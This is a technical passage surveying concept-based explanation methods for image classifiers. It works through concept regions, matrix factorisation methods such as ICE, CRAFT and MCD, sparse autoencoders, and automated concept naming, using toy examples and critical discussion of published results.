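The concept-vector methods so far all assume that one direction is enough to represent a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) show in *Concept Activation Regions* why it may not be. Suppose a layer has two activations and places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, so the classifier works. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so no vector represents stripes well.

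Their alternative is a region that may curve or consist of several pieces. They first define a density, which is high where the examples with the concept are close by:

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, p) over positive examples p − average of κ(a, n) over negative examples n

Here a is a point in activation space, and κ measures how close two points are. A common choice is κ(a, b) = exp(−γ²‖a − b‖²), where γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. With γ = 1, a new animal at (0.9, 0.9) gets an average of 0.49 from the tiger and zebra and 0.03 from the lion and cow. Its density is therefore about 0.46, and the positive value indicates stripes. In practice a support vector classifier, which only needs some of the examples, draws the boundary of the region. The score that replaces TCAV is simply the share of a class's images that fall inside:

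TCAR = (number of images in class k inside the region) / (number of images in class k)

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on MNIST with the concepts loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature, using 200 images with each concept and 200 without. They compared the scores for each digit with the share of its images labelled as having the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV. On CUB-200, it was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV.

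These results are weaker evidence for TCAR than they seem. The MNIST concept labels depend only on the digit, so every 2 counts as having a loop and every 7 as having a vertical line, however the person wrote it. A region that separates the right digits from the others would therefore reach a perfect correlation even if it didn't represent loops at all. The comparison is also unfair to TCAV, which measures whether a concept affects the class score rather than how often the concept is present. TCAR contains no information about the class score, so it could rate sky as highly relevant to planes even if sky had no effect on the classifier's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a version that combines the region with the gradient of the class score, but this comparison doesn't include it.

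The advantage of curved boundaries also depends on the network. The last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier has only five activations, and flat boundaries generally work better with more dimensions. On a ResNet-50, a larger network fine-tuned on CUB-200, the region classifiers identified concepts with 89% accuracy and the linear ones with 87%, so a vector may often be good enough for large classifiers.

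Regions can also help interpret concepts that a network learns without concept labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a self-explaining network on MNIST, which learned five unnamed concepts, and compared them with their four labelled concepts. One learned concept correlated at 0.71 with vertical lines, another at 0.71 with horizontal lines and a third at 0.57 with loops. The other two had no clear match.

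### Searching every layer of an MNIST classifier

ACE examines one layer at a time, but some later work searches the whole network. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) discovers concepts throughout an image network without labels and estimates how strongly concepts in different layers are connected. *In Search of Meaning* (Bíla and Farkaš, 2025), a small pilot study, combines supervised and unsupervised search at every layer of three-layer MNIST classifiers.

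For the supervised part, they chose four visual concepts and trained a region classifier for each one at each layer. For the unsupervised part, they clustered the same activations without fixing the number of clusters in advance. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest ones. They then trained region classifiers to recognise the clusters and compared their average accuracy on test images with that of the concept classifiers.

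The classifiers recognised clusters more accurately than human concepts, and accuracy for both was higher in layers closer to the output. Bíla and Farkaš point out that the first result is to be expected, because the points in a cluster lie close together, while images with the same concept may be scattered. They link the second to the idea that a network untangles the classes layer by layer.

The increase towards the output could have little to do with strokes, because the last layers separate the digits and so make any concept closely tied to certain digits easier to recognise. The clusters also contain whole images, whereas ACE's contain patches, and they may simply correspond to digits or to styles of writing them. Comparing average accuracies doesn't show whether any cluster matches a loop or a line. It would be more direct to count how many images in each cluster contain each concept,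 then check whether any match between cluster and concept holds among images of the same digit.

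## Splitting activations into parts by matrix factorisation

Clustering assigns each image patch to exactly one concept, which is awkward when a patch contains two. A patch cut from the corner of a 7 shows part of the top stroke and part of the downstroke, but k-means has to put it in one group or the other. Matrix factorisation can represent a patch as a mixture of several concepts in different amounts.

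### One equation, several methods

Suppose we run n patches through the classifier, record p activations for each, and stack them into a matrix A with n rows and p columns. We then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ U W

Each of the k rows of W is a concept vector, and together they form the dictionary. The entry of U in row i and column j measures how strongly patch i shows concept j. We rebuild a patch's activations by multiplying each concept vector by its strength and adding the results. The algorithm chooses U and W to minimise the squared differences between A and UW.

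Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that several discovery methods solve this same problem and differ only in their constraints on U and W. We can see the differences in a toy layer with three activations, using three patches from a 7: one with only the top stroke, (2, 1, 0); one with only the downstroke, (0, 1, 2); and the corner with both, (2, 2, 2). We use each method to find two concepts.

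| Method | Constraint | Concept vectors for the three patches |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | (2, 1.5, 1) and (0, 1, 2), or the mirror image |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Concept vectors at right angles; strengths of either sign | (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), before scaling |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | As SVD, after subtracting the average patch | (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1), before scaling |
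| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in U or W | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) |

The corner patch is equally far from the other two, so k-means groups it with either one by chance. If it joins the top stroke, the cluster's centre lies halfway between them and the total squared error is 2.5. The other three methods rebuild all the patches exactly, but only NMF returns the two strokes. The SVD vectors roughly represent "amount of ink" and "top stroke rather than downstroke", and PCA finds the same pair in the opposite order.

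Fel and colleagues applied k-means, PCA and NMF to the last layer of three ImageNet classifiers, and NMF came between the other two on both reconstruction error and stability. For ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They also repeated the search on different subsets of the images and measured how much the concept vectors changed. The vectors changed least with k-means (0.08), followed by NMF (0.14) and PCA (0.38). They prefer NMF as a compromise, which is reasonable, but k-means is also defensible if the main goal is to find the same concepts each time.

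### Why non-negative concepts tend to be parts

Lee and Seung (2001) attribute the contrast to cancellation. In our example, SVD builds the downstroke by subtracting the "top stroke rather than downstroke" vector from the general ink vector. NMF can't subtract, so whatever a concept vector adds to a patch stays there. A vector is therefore only useful for patches that contain everything in it, which favours small pieces that recur in many patches.

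Non-negativity also suits networks whose layers replace negative values with zero. If we remove the ink vector from the downstroke patch to see how the classifier responds, we are left with (−1, 0, 1). Such a layer could never produce this, so we would learn little from the classifier's response. Removing an NMF concept from a patch rebuilt by NMF never produces a negative activation.

NMF tends to find parts, but this is not guaranteed. It may not separate two parts that always appear together, and nearly every whole 7 has both a top stroke and a downstroke. Smaller patches help because some contain only one of these strokes. Fel and colleagues note that PCA, by contrast, may miss a dog's head if every picture of the dog shows it, because the head then adds no variation between pictures.

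### ICE: factorising every position in the image

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces the segments of ACE with positions in the network's activation grid. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 normally produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 activations at each position. ICE treats every position as a patch, so 1,300 images of one class give a matrix with 63,700 rows. Unlike ACE, ICE does not need a segmentation algorithm, resizing or grey fill.

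After this layer, ResNet-50 only averages the activations over all positions and computes a weighted sum for each class. If v holds the weights for class 7 and b is an offset, the score for a 7 is

score = Σⱼ ūⱼ (wⱼ · v) + r · v + b

where ūⱼ is the average strength of concept j in the image, wⱼ is its vector, and r is the average of whatever the factorisation failed to rebuild. The concept's weight, wⱼ · v, is the same for every image. In the toy layer, let v = (1, 0.5, 0.25). The top stroke then has a weight of 2.5 and the downstroke a weight of 1. The corner patch contains one unit of each and contributes 3.5, which is also what we get by applying v directly to (2, 2, 2).

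ICE is "invertible" because a researcher can turn the concept strengths back into activations. The researcher can then run the rest of the classifier on them and count how often the prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF was close behind and clustering was worst. With 30 or more concepts, using the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by about 2% to 5% for PCA and NMF.

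They then showed 157 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the same concept from five sets of examples. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. NMF also scored highest for an Inception-V3 classifier and a bird classifier, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The evidence against PCA as a source of readable concepts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for NMF over clustering.

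Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts chose the wrong answer most of the time, yet they reported 78% confidence, the same as people who saw NMF concepts. Confidence was clearly lower with PCA only for the bird classifier, at 61% compared with 80% for NMF.

### CRAFT: crops, sub-concepts and importance

CRAFT combines ACE's idea of looking at pieces of images with ICE's factorisation. For one class, the steps are:

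1. Collect the images that the classifier assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random rectangular crops, enlarge them to the classifier's input size and average each crop's activations over all positions.
3. Factorise the resulting matrix with NMF, using 25 concepts.
4. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.
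5. Score how much each concept matters to the class score.
6. For an individual image, draw a map of where each concept appears.

Using the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels in step 1 helps explain mistakes. In *CRAFT*, a ResNet-50 classifies a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts are dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the ski pants that people wear to clear snow.

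The crops need no grey fill, and many classifiers were trained with enlarged crops. But a rectangle can't follow an object's outline, so a crop of a bird's wing usually includes some sky. *CRAFT* also criticises ICE for treating grass at the top of an image as a different concept from grass at the bottom. I don't find this convincing as a general objection, because ICE stacks all positions into one matrix and can use the same concept vector for grass anywhere. ICE would separate the two only if the network's activations differed with position.

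Step 4 addresses a side effect of training. The last layers separate the classes by pushing all images of a class towards the same activations, which blends concepts that earlier layers keep apart. On our digits, this step might split a vague "top of a 7" concept into straight and curved strokes. In the paper's human study, most participants thought a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the broader concept.

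### Sobol importance and concept maps

For step 5, CRAFT replaces TCAV's derivative with a measure from engineering called the total Sobol index. It multiplies each concept's strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the classifier and records the score Y. After many repetitions, the index for concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

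The numerator is the variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed every other concept and varied only this one.

The index avoids both problems the derivative had in the earlier examples. It still detects a stroke whose effect has levelled off, because the random numbers also include cases where the stroke is weak or absent. Where the score was t × d, the product of the top stroke and the diagonal, each stroke alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance and their interaction for the remaining 1/7. The total index includes the interaction for both strokes, so each gets 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1, which shows that the strokes interact.

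However, because the indices are based on variance, they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score. If the score is a weighted sum of the concepts, each index is proportional to the square of the concept's contribution, so a concept that adds 2.5 to the score gets the same index as one that subtracts 2.5. A user who sees a high index could therefore mistake evidence against the class for evidence for it.

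To test the ranking, *CRAFT* removed concepts from the activations in order of importance, and also added them back in that order. On more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster during removal and rose faster during addition with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's. Fel and colleagues later proved that four simpler measures give the best possible order for this test when only a weighted sum follows the chosen layer. One of them sets each concept to zero and records the change in the class score. Sobol indices can't improve on these measures in that case, so they are most useful at earlier layers.

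The maps in step 6 require the gradient of a concept's strength with respect to the pixels. This gradient is hard to compute because no simple formula gives the strength. CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and solves an optimisation problem to find the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the new image's activations. It then uses implicit differentiation to work out how the solution changes when the activations change slightly, without going back through the solver's steps. Back-propagation extends the gradient to the pixels, and the user gets a separate heatmap for each concept, such as "dirt" or "ski pants".

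### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

ICE and CRAFT choose concepts that rebuild the activations well, and the classifier may be sensitive to exactly the part they lose. *FACE* demonstrates this with images that a ResNet-34 had classified perfectly. When the classifier received activations rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts, its accuracy on trains fell to 40%. FACE adds a penalty to NMF for changing the predicted probabilities:

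‖A − UW‖² / 2 + λ · KL(original probabilities ‖ probabilities after rebuilding)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, using the rebuilt activations changed none of the predictions in that comparison. On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the average KL from 0.400 to 0.221 for MobileNetV2, but only from 0.240 to 0.220 for ResNet-34. The paper has no human study, so it is unclear whether the new concepts are as easy to understand. In one of its examples, CRAFT attributes the label "gray hair" to the hair, whereas FACE attributes it to facial features.

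CRAFT's quality also varies with the network. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) ran it on 90 saved versions of three types of network, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. As ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate, removing CRAFT's top concepts hurt their predictions more, as it should. For the older VGG16, the effect stayed small. Less encouragingly, the explanations for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny depended less on the trained weights at higher accuracy, since scrambling the weights changed them less.

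The factorisation step is still used. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) finds concepts with CRAFT's version of NMF, then trains a new classifier to reason over a graph of those concepts.

### MCD: a concept with more than one direction

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept such as a wheel, which can look different from the side and from the front. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets each concept be a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin of activation space.

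Like ICE, MCD starts from the activations at each position of the last layer. It describes each activation vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. A vector can be rebuilt from just a few others in the same plane, so vectors in the same plane tend to appear in each other's combinations, and a clustering algorithm uses this to group them. PCA then finds the main directions within each group, and these define one concept. Everything at right angles to all the concepts goes into a remainder.

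Because the concepts and the remainder together fill the whole space, an image's average activation vector φ splits into one piece per concept in exactly one way. The class score splits along with it:

score − b = φ₁ · v + φ₂ · v + … + φ_remainder · v

For a photograph of a police van, the windows and livery contributed most to the score, and only the remainder lowered it. The contributions add up exactly, which is convenient, but this follows from linear algebra. It would also hold for random subspaces that didn't overlap, so it can't show that the concepts are good.

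The size of the remainder is more informative. Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness as

η = 1 − |v_remainder|² / |v|²

where v_remainder is the part of the class's weight vector that no concept covers. In our toy layer, the two strokes cover all but a sliver of v, and η is 0.99. The score comes directly from the classifier's weights. It therefore differs from completeness in the usual sense, which asks how much accuracy the concepts recover.

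On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 147. Vielhaben and colleagues present this as a thirtyfold gain in conciseness, but each MCD concept had 44 dimensions on average, or roughly 210 directions in total, which is more than PCA used. MCD therefore gives a person fewer concepts to read, but each one can hide a good deal of variety. The comparison labels the PCA method ICE, although ICE's creators had recommended NMF.

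Completeness can also reveal differences between classifiers. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", it was 0.89 for one ResNet-50 and 0.49 for another trained with a newer procedure. The evidence in the newer one is evidently spread over many more directions, so a few concepts explain less of it.

### HU-MCD: segments that people recognise

MCD's heatmaps come from a coarse grid and often look like blocks that cut across objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, HU-MCD, that starts from recognisable regions instead. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline regions in 400 images per class. It keeps regions that cover at least 1% of the image, then groups their activations and builds subspaces as MCD does.

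It is hard to run an irregular region through a classifier without filling in its surroundings. HU-MCD does this by carrying the region's outline through the layers and excluding what lies outside it, as ConEx later did. The first layer still processes the whole image, because padding the region's edge there could erase the shape of something small, like a tyre. This lets in a narrow band of the surroundings. If a region covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks its outline slightly so that a patch of background doesn't reveal the shape of the object in front of it.

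In a study using ten ImageNet classes, 41 participants again matched a highlighted region to a choice of five concepts, but this time they could select up to three, or none.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants found recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
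| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The gap in correct matches is large, and all of HU-MCD's advantages in the direct comparisons were statistically significant. MCD's concepts were often recognisable one at a time but hard to tell apart. This may be partly because the researchers made MCD produce at least five concepts per class so that there would be enough to choose from. The study left out ICE and CRAFT, so it doesn't show whether HU-MCD is easier to understand than NMF.

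Grobrügge and colleagues also masked concepts in 500 images in order of importance. Accuracy fell faster when they masked HU-MCD's concepts than when they masked those of ACE or MCD. When they started from a masked image and revealed concepts one by one, HU-MCD did as well as MCD or better, and ACE did little better than a random order. ACE was at a disadvantage in both tests because it ranks concepts once for the whole class, while the other two rank them separately for each image.

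SAM was trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn, which probably explains much of the gain in the human study. This training also means that HU-MCD looks for concepts among regions that people would pick out. If a classifier relies on something that crosses those boundaries, such as the contrast between an object and its background, HU-MCD could easily miss it.

### Choosing the layer and the number of concepts

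The user of any of these methods has to choose which layer's activations to factorise. Fel and colleagues compared four blocks of a ResNet-50 and found that both the concepts and the importance scores were generally better in later blocks. The last layer is also the only one where the contributions in ICE and MCD are exact, because only averaging and a weighted sum follow it. However, training has blended concepts the most in this layer. CRAFT can separate them into sub-concepts using an earlier layer, but the user must still decide which concepts to split and which earlier layer to use.

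The number of concepts is harder to choose. Our three toy patches have an exact NMF with two concepts, the strokes, and another with three, in which the corner is a separate concept. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which number is right. Even with the number fixed, a factorisation need not be unique.

Researchers have mostly chosen the number of concepts by convention. The human study of ICE used 10 per class, and CRAFT uses 25. *FACE* gives some support for 25, because its faithfulness scores on ImageNet and COCO rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. MCD adds concepts until it reaches a chosen completeness, and HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per image. Both rules improve on a fixed number by adapting to the class, but the user must instead choose a completeness target or decide how finely to segment the images.

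## Sparse autoencoders and the naming of what they find

Matrix factorisation usually finds a few dozen concepts in one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary of concept vectors for all classes, often with thousands of entries, but uses only a few of them for each image. Like NMF, it rebuilds a layer's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors. It differs mainly in having a larger dictionary and a small network that computes the weights in this sum.

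### Why the dictionary may need to be larger than the layer

In a layer with two activations, at most two concept vectors can be at right angles to each other. The layer can still represent three concepts, as long as they rarely appear together. For example, a top stroke might add (1, 0) to the activations, a downstroke (0, 1) and a loop (−0.6, −0.8). The first activation then responds to both top strokes and loops, which makes it polysemantic. PCA can't recover all three concepts, because it never returns more vectors than the layer has activations.

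Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it causes interference. An image with both a top stroke and a loop has activations of (0.4, −0.8), which isn't close to the direction of either. Interference is weaker in a layer with thousands of activations, because the layer has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis behind SAEs formally: activations are approximately sums of a few vectors from a dictionary much larger than the layer, and any two vectors in the dictionary are almost perpendicular.

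An SAE's dictionary doesn't always need more entries than the classifier has activations. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, Antonio De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three classifiers. (This is not the De Santis behind the MNIST addition task.) The dictionary had 8,192 entries for 2,048 activations on ImageNet, 512 for 512 on birds, and 512 for 2,048 on skin lesions. With the rebuilt activations, each classifier kept 96% to 98% of its original accuracy. The researchers kept the dictionaries small partly to save money on naming, but the result suggests that an SAE can work without extra entries when the classifier has few classes.

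### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

The encoder turns the activations a into strengths h, and the decoder turns the strengths back into activations â:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The rows of W_D are the concept vectors, and the offsets b_D and b_E are learned along with the weights. Training minimises

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets the price of using them.

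In this example, the three concept vectors above are also the encoder's weights, b_D is zero, and every entry of b_E is −0.5. A 7 with both strokes might have activations (2, 1.5).

1. **Encode.** The top stroke scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the downstroke 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the loop 2 × (−0.6) + 1.5 × (−0.8) − 0.5 = −2.9.
2. **Apply ReLU.** The strengths are (1.5, 1, 0).
3. **Decode.** 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 1).
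4. **Compute the loss.** Both activations are off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 and the loss is 0.75.

If we run the image with a top stroke and a loop through the same SAE, all three scores are negative, so no feature activates. Training would adjust the weights and offsets to reduce such errors, but only to the extent that these images are common.

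CRAFT must solve an optimisation problem to find the strengths for a new image, whereas an SAE needs only one pass through the encoder. Mencattini and colleagues note that the encoder may return worse strengths than the optimisation would. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the network's behaviour. The sparsity term reflects what people find readable, and it causes several of the problems below.

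### Ways to keep most entries at zero

The L1 penalty, λ‖h‖₁, also shrinks every strength, even for concepts that are clearly present. If the right strength is 3 and λ = 0.6, the loss (3 − h)² + 0.6h is lowest at h = 2.7. Other designs avoid this by choosing which entries to keep and leaving their strengths unchanged. The table shows each rule applied to four scores from a busy street scene and four from a picture of a plain wall, assuming the concept vectors are at right angles.

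| Rule | Street | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.6 | 2.7, 1.7, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 | 3, 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3, 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps the K highest scores for each image. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) tested this rule on MNIST images long before anyone used it to explain networks. TopK is simple and needs no sparsity penalty, but it gives a photo of a busy street no more concepts than a photo of a blank wall. BatchTopK keeps the n × K highest scores across a batch of n images, so a complicated image can have more concepts than a plain one, but the number also depends on the other images in the batch. JumpReLU sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. It still needs a penalty, usually on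 the number of nonzero scores instead of their sum.

None of these rules determines how sparse the result should be. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the choice of K an open problem and propose sparsemax, a function that computes a separate cutoff for each input from that input's scores. In their illustration, it assigns six concepts to complex images and two to simple ones.

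The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the dictionary and can use any of these rules. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first m₁ entries must rebuild the activations by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full size:

loss = Σᵢ ‖a − (reconstruction from the first mᵢ entries)‖²

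plus any sparsity penalty. With sizes of 100 and 1,000, for example, the first 100 entries have to cover every image on their own, so they tend to represent broad concepts such as "bird". The other 900 can add details.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. For example, a small dictionary may have one entry for bridges where a larger one has separate entries for arch bridges and suspension bridges. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) found such a pair in its dictionary, and *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that enlarging the dictionary makes splitting worse. Splitting can be useful, as when an entry for "bank" divides into river banks and investment banks, an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It is a problem when the classifier relies on bridges in general and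 the dictionary no longer has an entry for them.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose every bird adds (1, 0) to the activations and a penguin adds a further (0, 1), giving (1, 1). Separate "bird" and "penguin" entries would each have a strength of 1, for a total of 2. But a penguin entry pointing along (1, 1) can rebuild the activations alone with a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours a "bird" entry that stays at zero for penguins. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference between splitting and absorption in terms of sets. After a clean split, the narrow entries together cover everything the broad one did, whereas after absorption the broad entry misses part of a concept it should contain.

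Someone who looks only at the images with the highest "bird" strengths would see birds and miss the absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes detecting it by training a linear classifier for birds, much as TCAV does, and looking for images where the classifier responds strongly but the "bird" entry doesn't. If another entry active on those images points in a similar direction to the classifier, it has probably absorbed the concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. Those rates were measured in language models, using the first letters of words as the concepts, so the rates for images could be quite different. Matryoshka training should help, since the early entries have to represent penguins without the later ones, but it doesn't prevent absorption between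 entries in the same group.

Composition means that one entry stands for a combination of concepts that often occur together. Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between treating the corner of a 7 as one concept and treating it as the sum of two strokes, but an L1 penalty favours the single concept. If we scale the vectors for the strokes, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and for the corner, (2, 2, 2), to length 1, the two strokes need a total strength of 4.47 and the corner needs only 3.46. Where corners are common, the penalty therefore pushes the SAE away from the strokes a person would name.

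A vision transformer, the most common type of large image encoder, divides a picture into a grid of patches and computes activations for each. An SAE usually processes these patches separately, which creates a further problem. Mencattini and colleagues show that shuffling the patches leaves the usual SAE loss unchanged, so training does not encourage neighbouring patches of grass to use the same entry. The resulting concept maps have holes inside objects. Their Spatial-SAE divides each patch's strengths into a smooth part, which should be similar in neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On synthetic data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. It also gave more coherent regions on DINOv2, a large encoder trained without labels, but rebuilt fine detail less well, which could matter if a classifier relies on texture.

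### From a dictionary entry to a name

The obvious way to name an entry is to look at the images that activate it most and say what they have in common. Doing this by hand is practical for 25 concepts but not for 8,192, so researchers have automated it.

Rao and colleagues don't need to look at images at all. They apply an SAE to CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures so that its image encoder and its text encoder give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A concept vector p from the image encoder can then be compared directly with the text vector T(v) of any word v:

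name = the word v with the highest cosine similarity between p and T(v)

The SAE was trained on a large collection of captioned web images, and its concepts were named using the 20,000 most frequent English words. People judged these concepts to be more consistent than CLIP's individual neurons, and their names more accurate. Both were worse when the best word was a poor match, so users can treat a poor match as a warning.

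The available names depend on the vocabulary. Arch bridges and suspension bridges both got the name "bridge" until the researchers added more specific terms to the vocabulary. When they removed "bridge" as well, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", apparently after cities with famous bridges of the two kinds. A user who saw "lisbon" in an explanation could easily conclude that CLIP had recognised a city.

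A multimodal language model can write longer descriptions and doesn't require CLIP. Antonio De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate an entry, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. They choose half of the second group to look as similar as possible to the first, so the description has to capture the difference. They also forbid class names, because otherwise the explanation for a barn swallow might simply be "barn swallow".

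*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) checked such names automatically for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers blacked out every patch that didn't activate the entry before asking for a name. When they also supplied the original question and answer, CLIP ranked the correct name first for 45% of entries, compared with 15% for an earlier method. But the new method produced only 602 names for visual or mixed concepts, down from 1,391, and ranking the correct name first is easier in a shorter list. More than 2,000 of the 5,000 entries examined got no name of any kind.

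Context can also cause an entry to be misnamed. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) describes an entry that responds to licence plates but may be named "car" because the pictures all show cars. To avoid this, the method compares text with individual patches instead of whole images. In a small study, 32 people preferred the patch-based names overall for 15 entries on which the methods disagreed.

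Even a good name is only a guess about what activates the entry, so Antonio De Santis and colleagues ask GPT-4.1 to check a sample of images for each named concept instead of trusting the SAE's activation strengths. These checks are also unreliable. On bird attributes that people had labelled, GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels 69% of the time when it saw 25 images at once and 74% when it saw them one by one. Some of the disagreements probably come from mistakes in the labels, which were made by non-experts. Checking images one by one would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

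### Turning named concepts into a readable classifier

Once the entries have names, a linear classifier can use their strengths to predict the class. As in ICE, each concept contributes its strength times its weight, so the user can read the decision as a list of contributions. Rao and colleagues trained such classifiers for four datasets, using the same dictionary for all of them. With one of CLIP's larger encoders, the ImageNet classifier reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for a linear layer on CLIP's own output. On a dataset of scenes, accuracy was no lower than the linear layer's.

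Users can also edit the list of concepts. Rao and colleagues trained a version with five concepts per class to separate land birds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Removing every concept unrelated to birds raised accuracy on land birds against water backgrounds from 71% to 87%. Someone had to decide which concepts were about birds, so the edit depended on the names being right.

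Antonio De Santis and colleagues build their classifier from concepts that an existing classifier has already learned:

1. Train an SAE on the classifier's activations and remove entries that almost never respond.
2. Have GPT-4.1 name the remaining entries, and merge those with nearly identical names.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these marks from the original activations, then a linear classifier that uses few concepts per decision.

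They measure the last point by counting how many concepts are needed to make up 95% of a decision. If the absolute contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first three cover 90% and the first four 97%, so the count is four. The main results use classifiers with an average count of five. A news item from Engineers Ireland describes this as a restriction to five concepts per prediction. That slightly overstates the limit, because some images need more than five and other concepts can supply the remaining 5%.

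| Method | Original model | Test | Original accuracy | Readable version | Concepts per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.5% | No fixed limit |
| The same, as limited by Antonio De Santis and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.2% | 60.2% | About 5 |
| Antonio De Santis and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | About 5 |
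| Antonio De Santis and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CUB-200 | 76.7% | 73.7% | About 5 |
| Antonio De Santis and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | About 5 |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.2% | 78.4% | 64 on average |

The first two rows show how much the number of concepts matters. The classifier by Rao and colleagues loses less than a point with no limit on concepts, but about 20 points when five must explain nearly the whole decision. With the same limit, the method of Antonio De Santis and colleagues loses three to seven points, which is much better but still not negligible for skin lesions.

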